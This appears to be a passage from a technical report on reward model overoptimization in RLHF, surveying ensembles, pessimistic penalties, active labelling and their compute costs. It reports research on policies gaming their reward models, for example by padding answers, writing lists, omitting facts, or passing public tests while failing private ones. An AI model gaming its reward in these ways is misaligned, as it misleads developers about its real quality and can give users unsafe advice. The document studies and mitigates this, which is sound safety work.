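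Because it assumes a bell curve, the formula also underestimates how bad mistakes can be. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a response that nobody has compared is average in expectation, but the breezy answer about ibuprofen was rare, unlabelled and terrible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies "heavy-tailed" reward errors, where huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. It proves that, with such errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the starting model, even with a KL penalty. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, but others may not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a related model in which pursuing a fixed objective too capably tends to end in catastrophe. It too concludes that the right amount of restraint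 gives good results.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human labellers, and they acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. A human labeller may pick an answer that only looks right. More labels average out random noise, but not a bias that the labellers share. If labellers like a reassuring tone, for example, a million comparisons will teach the reward model that preference more accurately than 10,000 would.

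### Labelling only the most informative pairs

The formula assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Active learning uses the current model to choose the pairs whose labels would improve it the most. It might be worth a dollar to compare an answer that gives a warning about warfarin with one that doesn't, but not to compare two answers that give the same warning in different words.

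The largest reported saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They had a 9-billion-parameter model write 16 responses to each prompt, then requested a label for the pair on which their reward model's 100 small extra scoring heads disagreed most. They updated both models after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained the standard way on 200,000. At a dollar per label, that would save 180,000 dollars and bring the result within the small team's budget.

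A version that made the same frequent updates but requested labels for random pairs also beat the standard method, so pair selection doesn't account for all of the gain. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labels and also graded the final policies. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that extrapolates well beyond their data.

Other results are much less encouraging for reward models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 open-weight models, selected pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, and used an AI judge to label them. With direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs beat 60,000 random ones. But reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset, and random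 selection worked well for them. Choosing the pairs with the greatest uncertainty, much as Asghari and colleagues did, was no better than random selection for reward models and worse for DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also takes a lot of compute, because 30 models have to answer every prompt.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting pairs. It tested one selection method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, using DPO with fresh responses from the model being trained. Training on selected pairs did no better than training on random pairs at producing preferred responses, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Selection did help one 2-billion-parameter model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

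Researchers disagree about which pairs are informative. Melikidze and colleagues favour pairs with a large gap between the two answers, while *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, because the reward model is least sure about them. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a human labeller comparing two equally good answers is equally likely to pick either, so the developer may have to pay for several verdicts on each pair. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that selection methods perform more alike when labels are very noisy or models are larger.

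A small team therefore shouldn't count on a tenfold saving. Collecting labels in several rounds, each on the latest model's own responses, seems more reliable than a clever selection rule. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a few rounds provide much of it. Each round requires more training, but for a small model that costs far less than the labels.

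### What no number of comparisons can reveal

A comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that this can make it impossible to identify the best policy. Suppose two policies differ only in that one corrects the dangerous warfarin answer and the other improves the wording of a poem. A developer who cares most about safety and one who cares most about poetry would agree on the better answer to each prompt, so they would collect identical comparisons. Any algorithm that learns only from these comparisons must give both developers the same policy, which is wrong for one of them.

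The Bradley-Terry formula infers how much better one answer is from how often people prefer it, but that frequency doesn't show how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, but nearly everyone also prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, so the formula would treat the two differences as about the same size. Most datasets also contain only one verdict per pair, so the frequency can't be measured for individual pairs.

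Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that the loss can be large even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons. They treat post-training as choosing which of a model's existing strategies to apply to which questions. In their simplest example, the model can't tell three questions apart and has to use one strategy for all of them. With invented values, it looks like this:

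| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 of 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 of 6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 of 6 |

Strategy C is the best overall but never ranks first on any question, and standard training on comparisons favours A. C might be always checking for drug interactions, which makes most answers slightly tedious but occasionally matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues think this problem mostly affects reasoning, where labellers mark down a model for double-checking its work, and may matter less for safety training, though the medical example gives some reason to doubt that it matters less there.

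This is consistent with the formula of Aouad and colleagues, because their policy chooses separately for each prompt and so needs only a ranking. But real training changes many answers at once. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples during a DPO run, the average improved but 27% of the examples got worse.

A fairly cheap remedy is to ask labellers how much better one answer is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 such judgements by asking labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The labellers said this took 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison, which would add 600 to 1,000 dollars to the cost of 10,000 comparisons. In a test with pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, training on these amounts picked the labeller's preferred policy 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on ordinary comparisons.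 In full-scale training the gains were smaller, and the resulting model did worse on style.

A developer may not need a numerical score for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that a small number of scores is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, and that the number needed grows far more slowly than the number of strategies. They suggest that labellers could simply flag especially poor responses. For the warfarin question, labellers could tick a box when an answer might hurt someone.

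## Training several reward models instead of one

The reward models in an ensemble mostly give similar scores to responses that resemble the comparisons they were trained on, but their scores may differ for unusual responses, such as the breezy answer to the warfarin question.

Adding reward models to an ensemble takes mostly compute, because they need no extra labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained every member on all the available comparisons, because a reward model that sees less data performs worse. The members differed only in their random seed, which sets the order of the training data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score.

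### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues tested three rules for combining the members' scores. The first takes the mean, and the second takes the lowest score. The third takes the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The second and third rules are both forms of pessimism.

Here is how the rules would treat some invented scores from three reward models, with λ at 0.5:

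| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Breezy, one model wrong | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.05 |
| Breezy, one model badly wrong | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −1.13 |
| Breezy, all models wrong | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

In the second row, all three rules rank the breezy answer below the careful one. In the third, Model 1's error is large enough to pull the mean above 2, so only the pessimistic rules still rank the careful answer higher. In the last row, every rule ranks the dangerous answer higher because there is no disagreement between the models to penalize.

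Taking the minimum score involves no setting to tune, but it can be too cautious. If one member underrates a good answer, the policy learns to avoid that answer even when the other members score it highly.

The models' scores may also not be comparable. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so all of a model's scores for a given prompt can shift by any constant without affecting the result. If Model 3 scored every warfarin answer ten points lower than the other two models did, the minimum would always be Model 3's score, and the other two would be useless. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. The penalty requires practically no extra data or compute. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's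 uncertainty, describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

### Large gains in a simulation

Coste and colleagues used open models to repeat Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose the better one. In one version of the dataset, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. They then trained ensembles of five reward models, most of which had 44 million parameters.

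In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Scoring by the ensemble's minimum or by the variance rule led to no overoptimization, but scoring by the mean did when the labels were noisy.

These percentages come from drawing 12,500 answers to each prompt, which no product would do. Choosing among that many answers gives a single reward model the most chances to err, so a developer who draws 16 should expect a much smaller benefit from using several reward models.

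In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight β of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final quality significantly. A developer who uses an ensemble therefore still needs a KL penalty, but a much weaker one.

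Using four reward models worked noticeably better than using three, but adding a fifth helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked well, so a developer shouldn't need many trial runs to choose one.

### Smaller gains with human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human comparisons and came to a less optimistic conclusion. They tested whether the source of the differences between ensemble members matters. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then turned each version into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

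The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. The largest ones for summarizing Reddit posts predicted human choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the team used the models to pick the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices, which suggests that they shared some errors.

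The team then compared ensembles of five. For the largest models on the Reddit task, the chosen summaries beat those of the starting model at these rates, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward model | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five, same pretraining run, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five, different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

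Both ensembles combined scores by taking the mean. The mean usually matched or nearly matched the best of the other rules, and the minimum did worse. Coste and colleagues found the opposite with noisy labels. The more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the Reddit task. A developer can apply all the rules to the same scores, so trying each in best-of-n before choosing one for training takes little extra compute.

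Ensembles helped in reinforcement learning too, but overoptimization still occurred. It was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles of models from different pretraining runs. Neither kind of ensemble helped much when the task was to write summaries that stick to the facts of the source.

Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that the policy picked up even when it trained against their best ensembles. The helpful assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the comparisons were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When trained for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

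The ensembles didn't prevent these habits because every member rewarded them. In the Reddit comparisons, for instance, people slightly preferred longer summaries. All the reward models learned this preference, and training amplified it far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty fairly well for responses similar to those in the comparisons, but underestimate it for very different ones, where the members can all make the same wrong guess.

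This probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and averaging can reduce random errors, but it can't remove a bias that human labellers share, because every model in the ensemble learns it (see the last row of the first table).

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction mathematically. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, the gap between the trained policy's true quality and the best achievable quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so using four times as many would roughly halve the gap. But reward models built from the same base model can converge on the same flawed preferences, and adding more of them doesn't remove that part of the error.

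### What five full copies cost

An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes up 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Five take up 80 GB, which is all the memory on a standard H100, leaving none for processing text.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. With 50,000 comparisons of two 1,000-token responses, there are 100 million tokens, so one reward model requires

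6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak speed, training one reward model takes 3.3 hours. Five models take about 17 GPU hours, or $50 at $3 an hour, so the four extra models cost $40. The comparisons would cost $50,000 if people made them or $500 if an AI model did. Coste and colleagues went through their data five times. Doing the same here would raise the cost of the extra models to $200, which even the small team can afford.

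Scoring the policy's responses during training takes about two operations per parameter per token. For the roughly 980,000 responses in the main reinforcement-learning stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, four extra reward models would need 44 GPU hours, or about $130, if the responses were 1,000 tokens long. If every response reached 80,000 tokens, the initial limit in that stage, the cost would be over $10,000. The true cost would be higher, because the two-operation estimate leaves out some of the computation that long texts require.

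How much this adds to a training run depends on the size of the policy. If the policy also has 8 billion parameters, using five reward models instead of one increases the computation by about two thirds. Writing a response, comparing it with the starting model for the KL penalty and updating the policy take about ten operations per parameter for each token, and each reward model adds two, so the total rises from about twelve to twenty. Running time probably increases by less, since GPUs are much less efficient at writing text than at scoring it.

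For a small team that uses best-of-n, memory is a bigger problem than processing time. With 200 questions a day and 16 answers to each, five reward models would need about 11 minutes of computing a day. But the policy and the five reward models together take 96 GB, so they don't fit on one H100. Renting a second H100 all year would cost about $26,000, more than half the team's budget. Storing each parameter in one byte would let the models fit on one H100, at some risk to accuracy.

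Pretraining each reward model separately is much more expensive. Pretraining one 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 500,000 GPU hours. Four extra runs would take 2 million GPU hours and cost $6 million, which is 120 times the small team's budget, three times the open-weight project's, and up to 6% of the large laboratory's. In the Reddit experiment, separate pretraining improved the win rate by 2.7 points over an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run. The extra members of that cheaper ensemble would cost $40 at this size.

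Even a large laboratory would find it hard to justify four pretraining runs just for this, but it pretrains new models regularly, so it may already have several it could use. Eisenstein and colleagues published their 15 pretrained models for anyone to use, though the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

### Public base models as a source of diversity

A developer could avoid paying for pretraining by using models that other companies have already pretrained. It could build one reward model on Meta's Llama, another on Google's Gemma and a third on Alibaba's Qwen, and train all three on the same comparisons. No one seems to have directly tested whether this works as well as pretraining each model separately, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, but several studies give indirect evidence.

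The most encouraging study is *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The team trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models using the same data and settings, then had them score every possible one-token answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while the Gemma-based models favored words about love and relationships. The team traced the difference to the pretrained models.

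Reward models based on Llama and Gemma became more alike with more comparisons, but it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. A team with only 10,000 comparisons should therefore get more diversity from mixing base models than a laboratory with a million.

Reward models with different values can still make the same mistakes. Two models can score freedom and love differently while both overrating long answers. Christian and colleagues tested mostly single words, and single-word tests can't show whether a model gives higher scores to lists or longer answers.

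*BaseReward* (2025) gives some evidence that mixing also improves accuracy. It combined reward models built on two public models that handle both images and text. Adding a third, built on Qwen3 8B, raised the average score on text-only tests from 80.7 to 82.7. But the third model had trained only on text, so some of the gain may have come from specialization. The tests also measured only how well the ensemble judged existing responses.

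*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested training a policy against a mixed group of evaluators. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average verdict of four models: itself, a Llama model, a Mistral model and SmolLM3. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The evaluators were general language models answering a question about each solution, not reward models trained on comparisons, and the average included no penalty for disagreement.

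A possible reason for such failures is that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a group of AI judges provides, using a formula from survey statistics:

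effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging cancels only the part of the error that differs between judges, so k judges count as k when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1.

Kohli tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models judged pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for reward models, their errors had a correlation of 0.44. The nine judges were therefore worth about two independent ones, and five would be worth 1.8. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.3. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. On a different task, asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

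Using judges from different companies didn't help much. On that other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, two judges from the same company were only slightly more correlated than two from different companies, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Samples of ten human labels carried as much information as four to six independent ones on such tasks, so people's errors seem to overlap less than the judges' do.

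Kohli studied prompted judges, so the exact figures may not apply to trained reward models. But reward models in an ensemble usually train on the same comparisons, which gives them another source of shared errors. Before spending much on an ensemble, a developer can measure how often the models make the same errors, using a few hundred labelled pairs. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200.

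Mixing base models also creates a practical problem in reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes training the same policy, Tülu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. Results were significantly worse when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of the policy's own line of models, although both lines start from the same pretrained Llama model. Some of the reward models with the best test scores barely improved the policy. The experiment covered only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, because combining models that split it differently is complicated to implement.

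Best-of-n did not have this problem. Across 113 reward models, a higher test score generally meant better selected answers. Mixing public base models therefore looks most promising for best-of-n, where it takes about the same resources as an ensemble of identical base models. For reinforcement learning, it's safer to use reward models related to the policy unless a trial run shows that a mixture works. The *RewardBench 2* experiments used one reward model at a time, so the problem in reinforcement learning might be smaller with a mixed ensemble.

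### Sharing most of the parameters

The reward models in an ensemble can share most of their parameters. The design that needs the least compute uses one language model as a shared trunk and adds several small output layers, or heads, each of which produces its own score. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) gives the size of such an ensemble as M + kL, where M is the number of parameters in the trunk, L the number in each head and k the number of heads. In a typical 8-billion-parameter model, a head has about 4,000 parameters, so five heads add only about 20,000.

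In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three reward heads on a shared trunk with three complete reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. In both cases they used the lowest of the three scores as the reward, and they evaluated the policies with a larger gold reward model. The two ensembles performed about equally well, and both avoided the decline that occurred with a single reward model. The shared version needed one pass through the training data instead of three, and much less memory.

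This is a good result for a small team, but it comes from one dataset, with a gold model in place of people. All the heads work from the same internal representation of a response, so if the trunk represents the breezy answer as similar to good medical advice, every head will probably score it too highly. Ahmed and colleagues mention earlier work on summarization in which disagreement between heads was only weakly related to errors.

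A second design gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's layers. Training changes only these matrices. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted overoptimization better than heads on a shared trunk. Adapters save memory, since each is often about 1% of the size of the model and five would add less than 1 GB. But they save little scoring time, because adapters spread throughout the model change its calculations from the early layers on, and each member therefore still has to process every response separately.

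*UMM-RM* also mentions averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model, but there is no longer any disagreement between models to penalize.

These are the approximate costs for five members with 8 billion parameters each, compared with a single reward model:

| Type of ensemble | Memory for parameters | Full passes per response | Extra training (GPU hours) | Extra training cost |
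|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on a shared trunk | 16 GB | 1 | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| LoRA adapters | 17 GB | 5 | Up to 13 | Up to $40 |
| Full copies, different fine-tuning seeds | 80 GB | 5 | 13 | $40 |
| Full copies, different public base models | 80 GB | 5 | 13 | $40 |
| Full copies, separate pretraining runs | 80 GB | 5 | 2 million | $6 million |

*RewardUQ* compared several of the low-compute methods on the same data: ensembles of small neural-network heads, LoRA ensembles and two methods that estimate uncertainty from a single model. The training sets contained 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The main score went up when a model was confident and right, and down when it was confident and wrong.

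No method was best in every case, and the starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the trunk fixed did much better when they started from a public reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family than from a general language model. LoRA ensembles depended less on the starting point because they could adapt the whole model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, apparently because they were more often overconfident.

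A small team could therefore download a public reward model, add a few heads and train only the heads on its own comparisons. But all the heads would inherit whatever errors the public model has. *RewardUQ* measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates but didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show which method best prevents overoptimization.

The best measurement of how little a shared trunk can cost comes from ensembles of policies, not reward models. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, trained 16 versions of Qwen3-8B together on one H200 GPU. The versions shared everything except small LoRA adapters on the final layer, and each learned from its own random weighting of the same responses. Compared with a single policy, the overhead was:

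| | 8 policies | 16 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 7.7% | 16.8% |
| Time for the training step | 12.3% | 26.0% |
| Total running time | 3.6% | 7.7% |

Total running time rose by only 7.7% because most of it was spent generating responses, which took no longer than before. Each response came from one randomly chosen policy, so the number of responses stayed the same. A reward-model ensemble with adapters only on the final layer should add similarly little running time, since the shared layers would process each response only once.

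*POETS* also found some protection against a policy exploiting its reward. Menet and colleagues trained on programming problems with fewer than three public tests each on average, then checked the programs on about 37 private tests. A single policy with the same kind of fast-learning final layer improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones, while the ensemble improved on both. But the method uses disagreement to encourage exploration of uncertain responses, whereas pessimism discourages them. On the warfarin question, exploration could mean trying the breezy answer more often, and there would be no private tests to show that it was wrong.

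## Penalising uncertain rewards with a single reward model

Developers can penalise uncertain rewards without an ensemble if they have another way to estimate how uncertain each score is. Most methods that use a single reward model need no extra labels for training, but they can't make up for comparisons that leave out good answers.

### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Suppose 16 answers are equally good, and a reward model's score for each one is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 16 scores will be about 1.8 too high on average. With 100 answers, it will be about 2.5 too high. Picking the answer with the highest score therefore tends to pick one whose score is too high, even though the errors average out to zero across all answers. The problem is worse when some scores are less reliable than others, because the least reliable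 scores tend to have the largest errors.

The pessimistic score r − λs corrects for this. If λ is large enough, the true quality of every response is within λs of its score r, so r − λs is a lower bound on quality. Suppose a developer picks the answer with the highest lower bound. Its true quality is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the careful answer's. The careful answer's lower bound is in turn at most 2λs below its true quality, so

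quality of the chosen answer ≥ quality of the careful answer − 2λ × uncertainty about the careful answer

The breezy answer doesn't appear in this formula, so only the careful answer needs a reliable score. The reward model can overrate the breezy answer by any amount without doing harm, as long as s is large enough to cover the error.

The argument fails if s misses part of the error, such as a bias that all the labellers share, because r − λs may then no longer be a lower bound.

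### The data must include answers like the good ones

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that pessimism can succeed where simply maximising the estimated reward fails. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In a problem they construct with four possible responses, a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

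Rarely compared responses can get misleadingly high scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that won its only comparison gets the highest score the model allows, and plain maximisation uses that score without adjusting for how little data supports it.

The guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires the comparisons to be informative about the features that good responses have. Zhu and colleagues measure this coverage with a number, Λ, that is larger when coverage is worse. They prove that in the worst case no method can get the shortfall below a constant times Λ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. If Λ doubles, the developer needs four times as many comparisons for the same result, which at a dollar each would raise a $10,000 bill to $40,000.

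The data doesn't have to cover every possible response. Comparisons about other dangerous drug combinations would help with the warfarin question, because good answers to both have features in common. But if no comparison includes a warning about any drug interaction, nothing in pessimistic training favours responses that give such a warning.

The method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. Zhu and colleagues point out that the usual KL penalty is a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data covers. The penalty needs no extra labels or models, but it discourages every departure from the starting model, including improvements that the reward model can score reliably.

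### Caution: a penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize individual responses instead. Their method, "caution", reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards an AI agent for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the reward model and take its internal features after the first few layers (ten in the main experiments) as the target.
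2. Have the policy answer a set of ordinary prompts. Yu and colleagues used up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Nobody has to label the answers.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's features for these answers.
4. For each new answer, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. The distance tends to be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.
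5. Put the scores and distances on the same scale, subtract λ times the distance from the score, and choose the answer with the highest result.

Training the predictor would cost less than $2, even if it were as large as an 8-billion-parameter reward model. At that size, five passes through 5,000 answers of 500 tokens would take about half an hour on an H100. Using the predictor to score a response adds about as much compute as another pass through the reward model. For 980,000 responses of 1,000 tokens, that adds about $33, compared with $130 for four extra reward models.

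Yu and colleagues tested caution in best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy with 512 answers per problem, followed in brackets by the best accuracy at any number of answers:

| Answers chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
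|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

The improvement at 512 answers is large, but few products would generate that many. A developer who already used the best number of answers would gain only 3.3 points on GSM8K, 0.8 on MATH-500 and 1.2 on BigBench-Hard by adding the penalty to the reward model.

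On the two harder tests, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model's scores, so the scores were making the selection worse. A penalty can limit the damage from such a reward model, but the developer would do better to replace it.

Some of the gain also seems to come from formatting, because the prompts asked for the final answer in a particular format and the penalty favoured answers that used it. The warfarin question has no such format. The starting model gives the vague answer 69% of the time, so a strong penalty on unusual answers could favour the vague answer over the careful one. Yu and colleagues expect caution to work for safety too, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

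### Penalties that take almost no extra compute

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, did use safety data. Their reward model has an information bottleneck, which means it compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it and is trained to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. Responses that exploited the reward model tended to be far from the starting model's responses in the compressed space, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of that distance from the reward.

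The method uses the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model and adds only a little to the network. Measuring the distance requires responses from the starting model, but no labels for them. However, the researchers didn't see the same pattern in ordinary reward models, so a developer can't simply add the penalty to one it has downloaded.

The tests used policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. On prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred the Llama 2 policy trained with the uncertainty penalty 57.2% of the time and the one trained with the mean of an ensemble 10.5% of the time. The lead over a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty was sometimes much smaller. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 33.9% to 27.1% on the harmlessness prompts, but 64.8% to 11.3% on helpfulness. The KL penalty seems to have provided much of the safety benefit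 while reducing helpfulness.

A developer using someone else's reward model can change the training step instead. Training typically makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it scores below. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to move a response to the other side of the average. If a tiny change would be enough, they give the response little influence on training, or even a small influence in the opposite direction.

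Penalising uncertain rewards barely changed training time. A training step for a 1-billion-parameter model took 7.47 seconds with the method and 7.54 without it. The share of that model's summaries that a larger reward model scored above human-written ones rose from 21% to 60%. But a 3-billion-parameter model improved only from 89.9% to 91.2%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve at all.

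The method helped most when the reward model was trained on relatively few comparisons, which makes it attractive to a small team. It still needs a KL penalty, because quality collapsed with or without the method when the penalty was very weak. Most of the experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and measured summarization or general instruction following, not safety.

### Pessimism without a reward model

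Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward score to lower, so the pessimism must be applied to the policy itself. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into equal parts and train a separate LoRA adapter on each. They then make each response's probability roughly proportional to the lowest probability any adapter gives it. If one adapter gives the breezy answer a 20% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the method uses 0.1%.

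Training five adapters this way needs no extra labels, but each one learns from only a fifth of the comparisons. Most of the extra compute is needed when people use the model. The system draws a response from one adapter, keeps it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree, and otherwise tries again. If the lowest probability that any adapter gives each response adds up to 0.25 over all responses, the system needs four draws on average to get one answer. The adapters may agree on very little when answers are long, so Barla and colleagues also describe an approximation that combines them one token at a time. Every adapter then processes every token, which takes roughly five times the compute of a single policy.

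That hardly matters for a team answering 200 questions a day, but it would add up for a large laboratory because it applies to every conversation. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and good results at 34 billion.

They also describe two alternatives that train a single policy and so avoid this running cost. One changes the form of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the other adds ordinary training on demonstrations to DPO. The alternatives' guarantees hold only if the developer knows how likely the model that wrote the compared responses was to produce them, or has a model close enough to it. Developers who use public data often don't know these probabilities. For example, some of UltraFeedback's responses come from GPT-4, whose probabilities aren't public.

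### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can also send uncertain comparisons to a stronger model instead of lowering their scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 comparisons. It compares two responses directly, and its final layer estimates uncertainty from how far the pair is from the training data. Both steps take only one pass through one model. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead.

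On RewardBench, sending the uncertain pairs (42.5% of the total) to the judge raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, close to the 92.3% the judge achieved alone. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 89.1%. The test took 107 seconds without the judge, 609 seconds with the uncertain pairs sent to it, and 1,113 seconds with all pairs sent to it.

On RewardBench's safety questions, however, sending uncertain pairs raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while sending random pairs raised it to 91.6%. The reward model's mistakes on safety apparently weren't concentrated among the pairs it was uncertain about.

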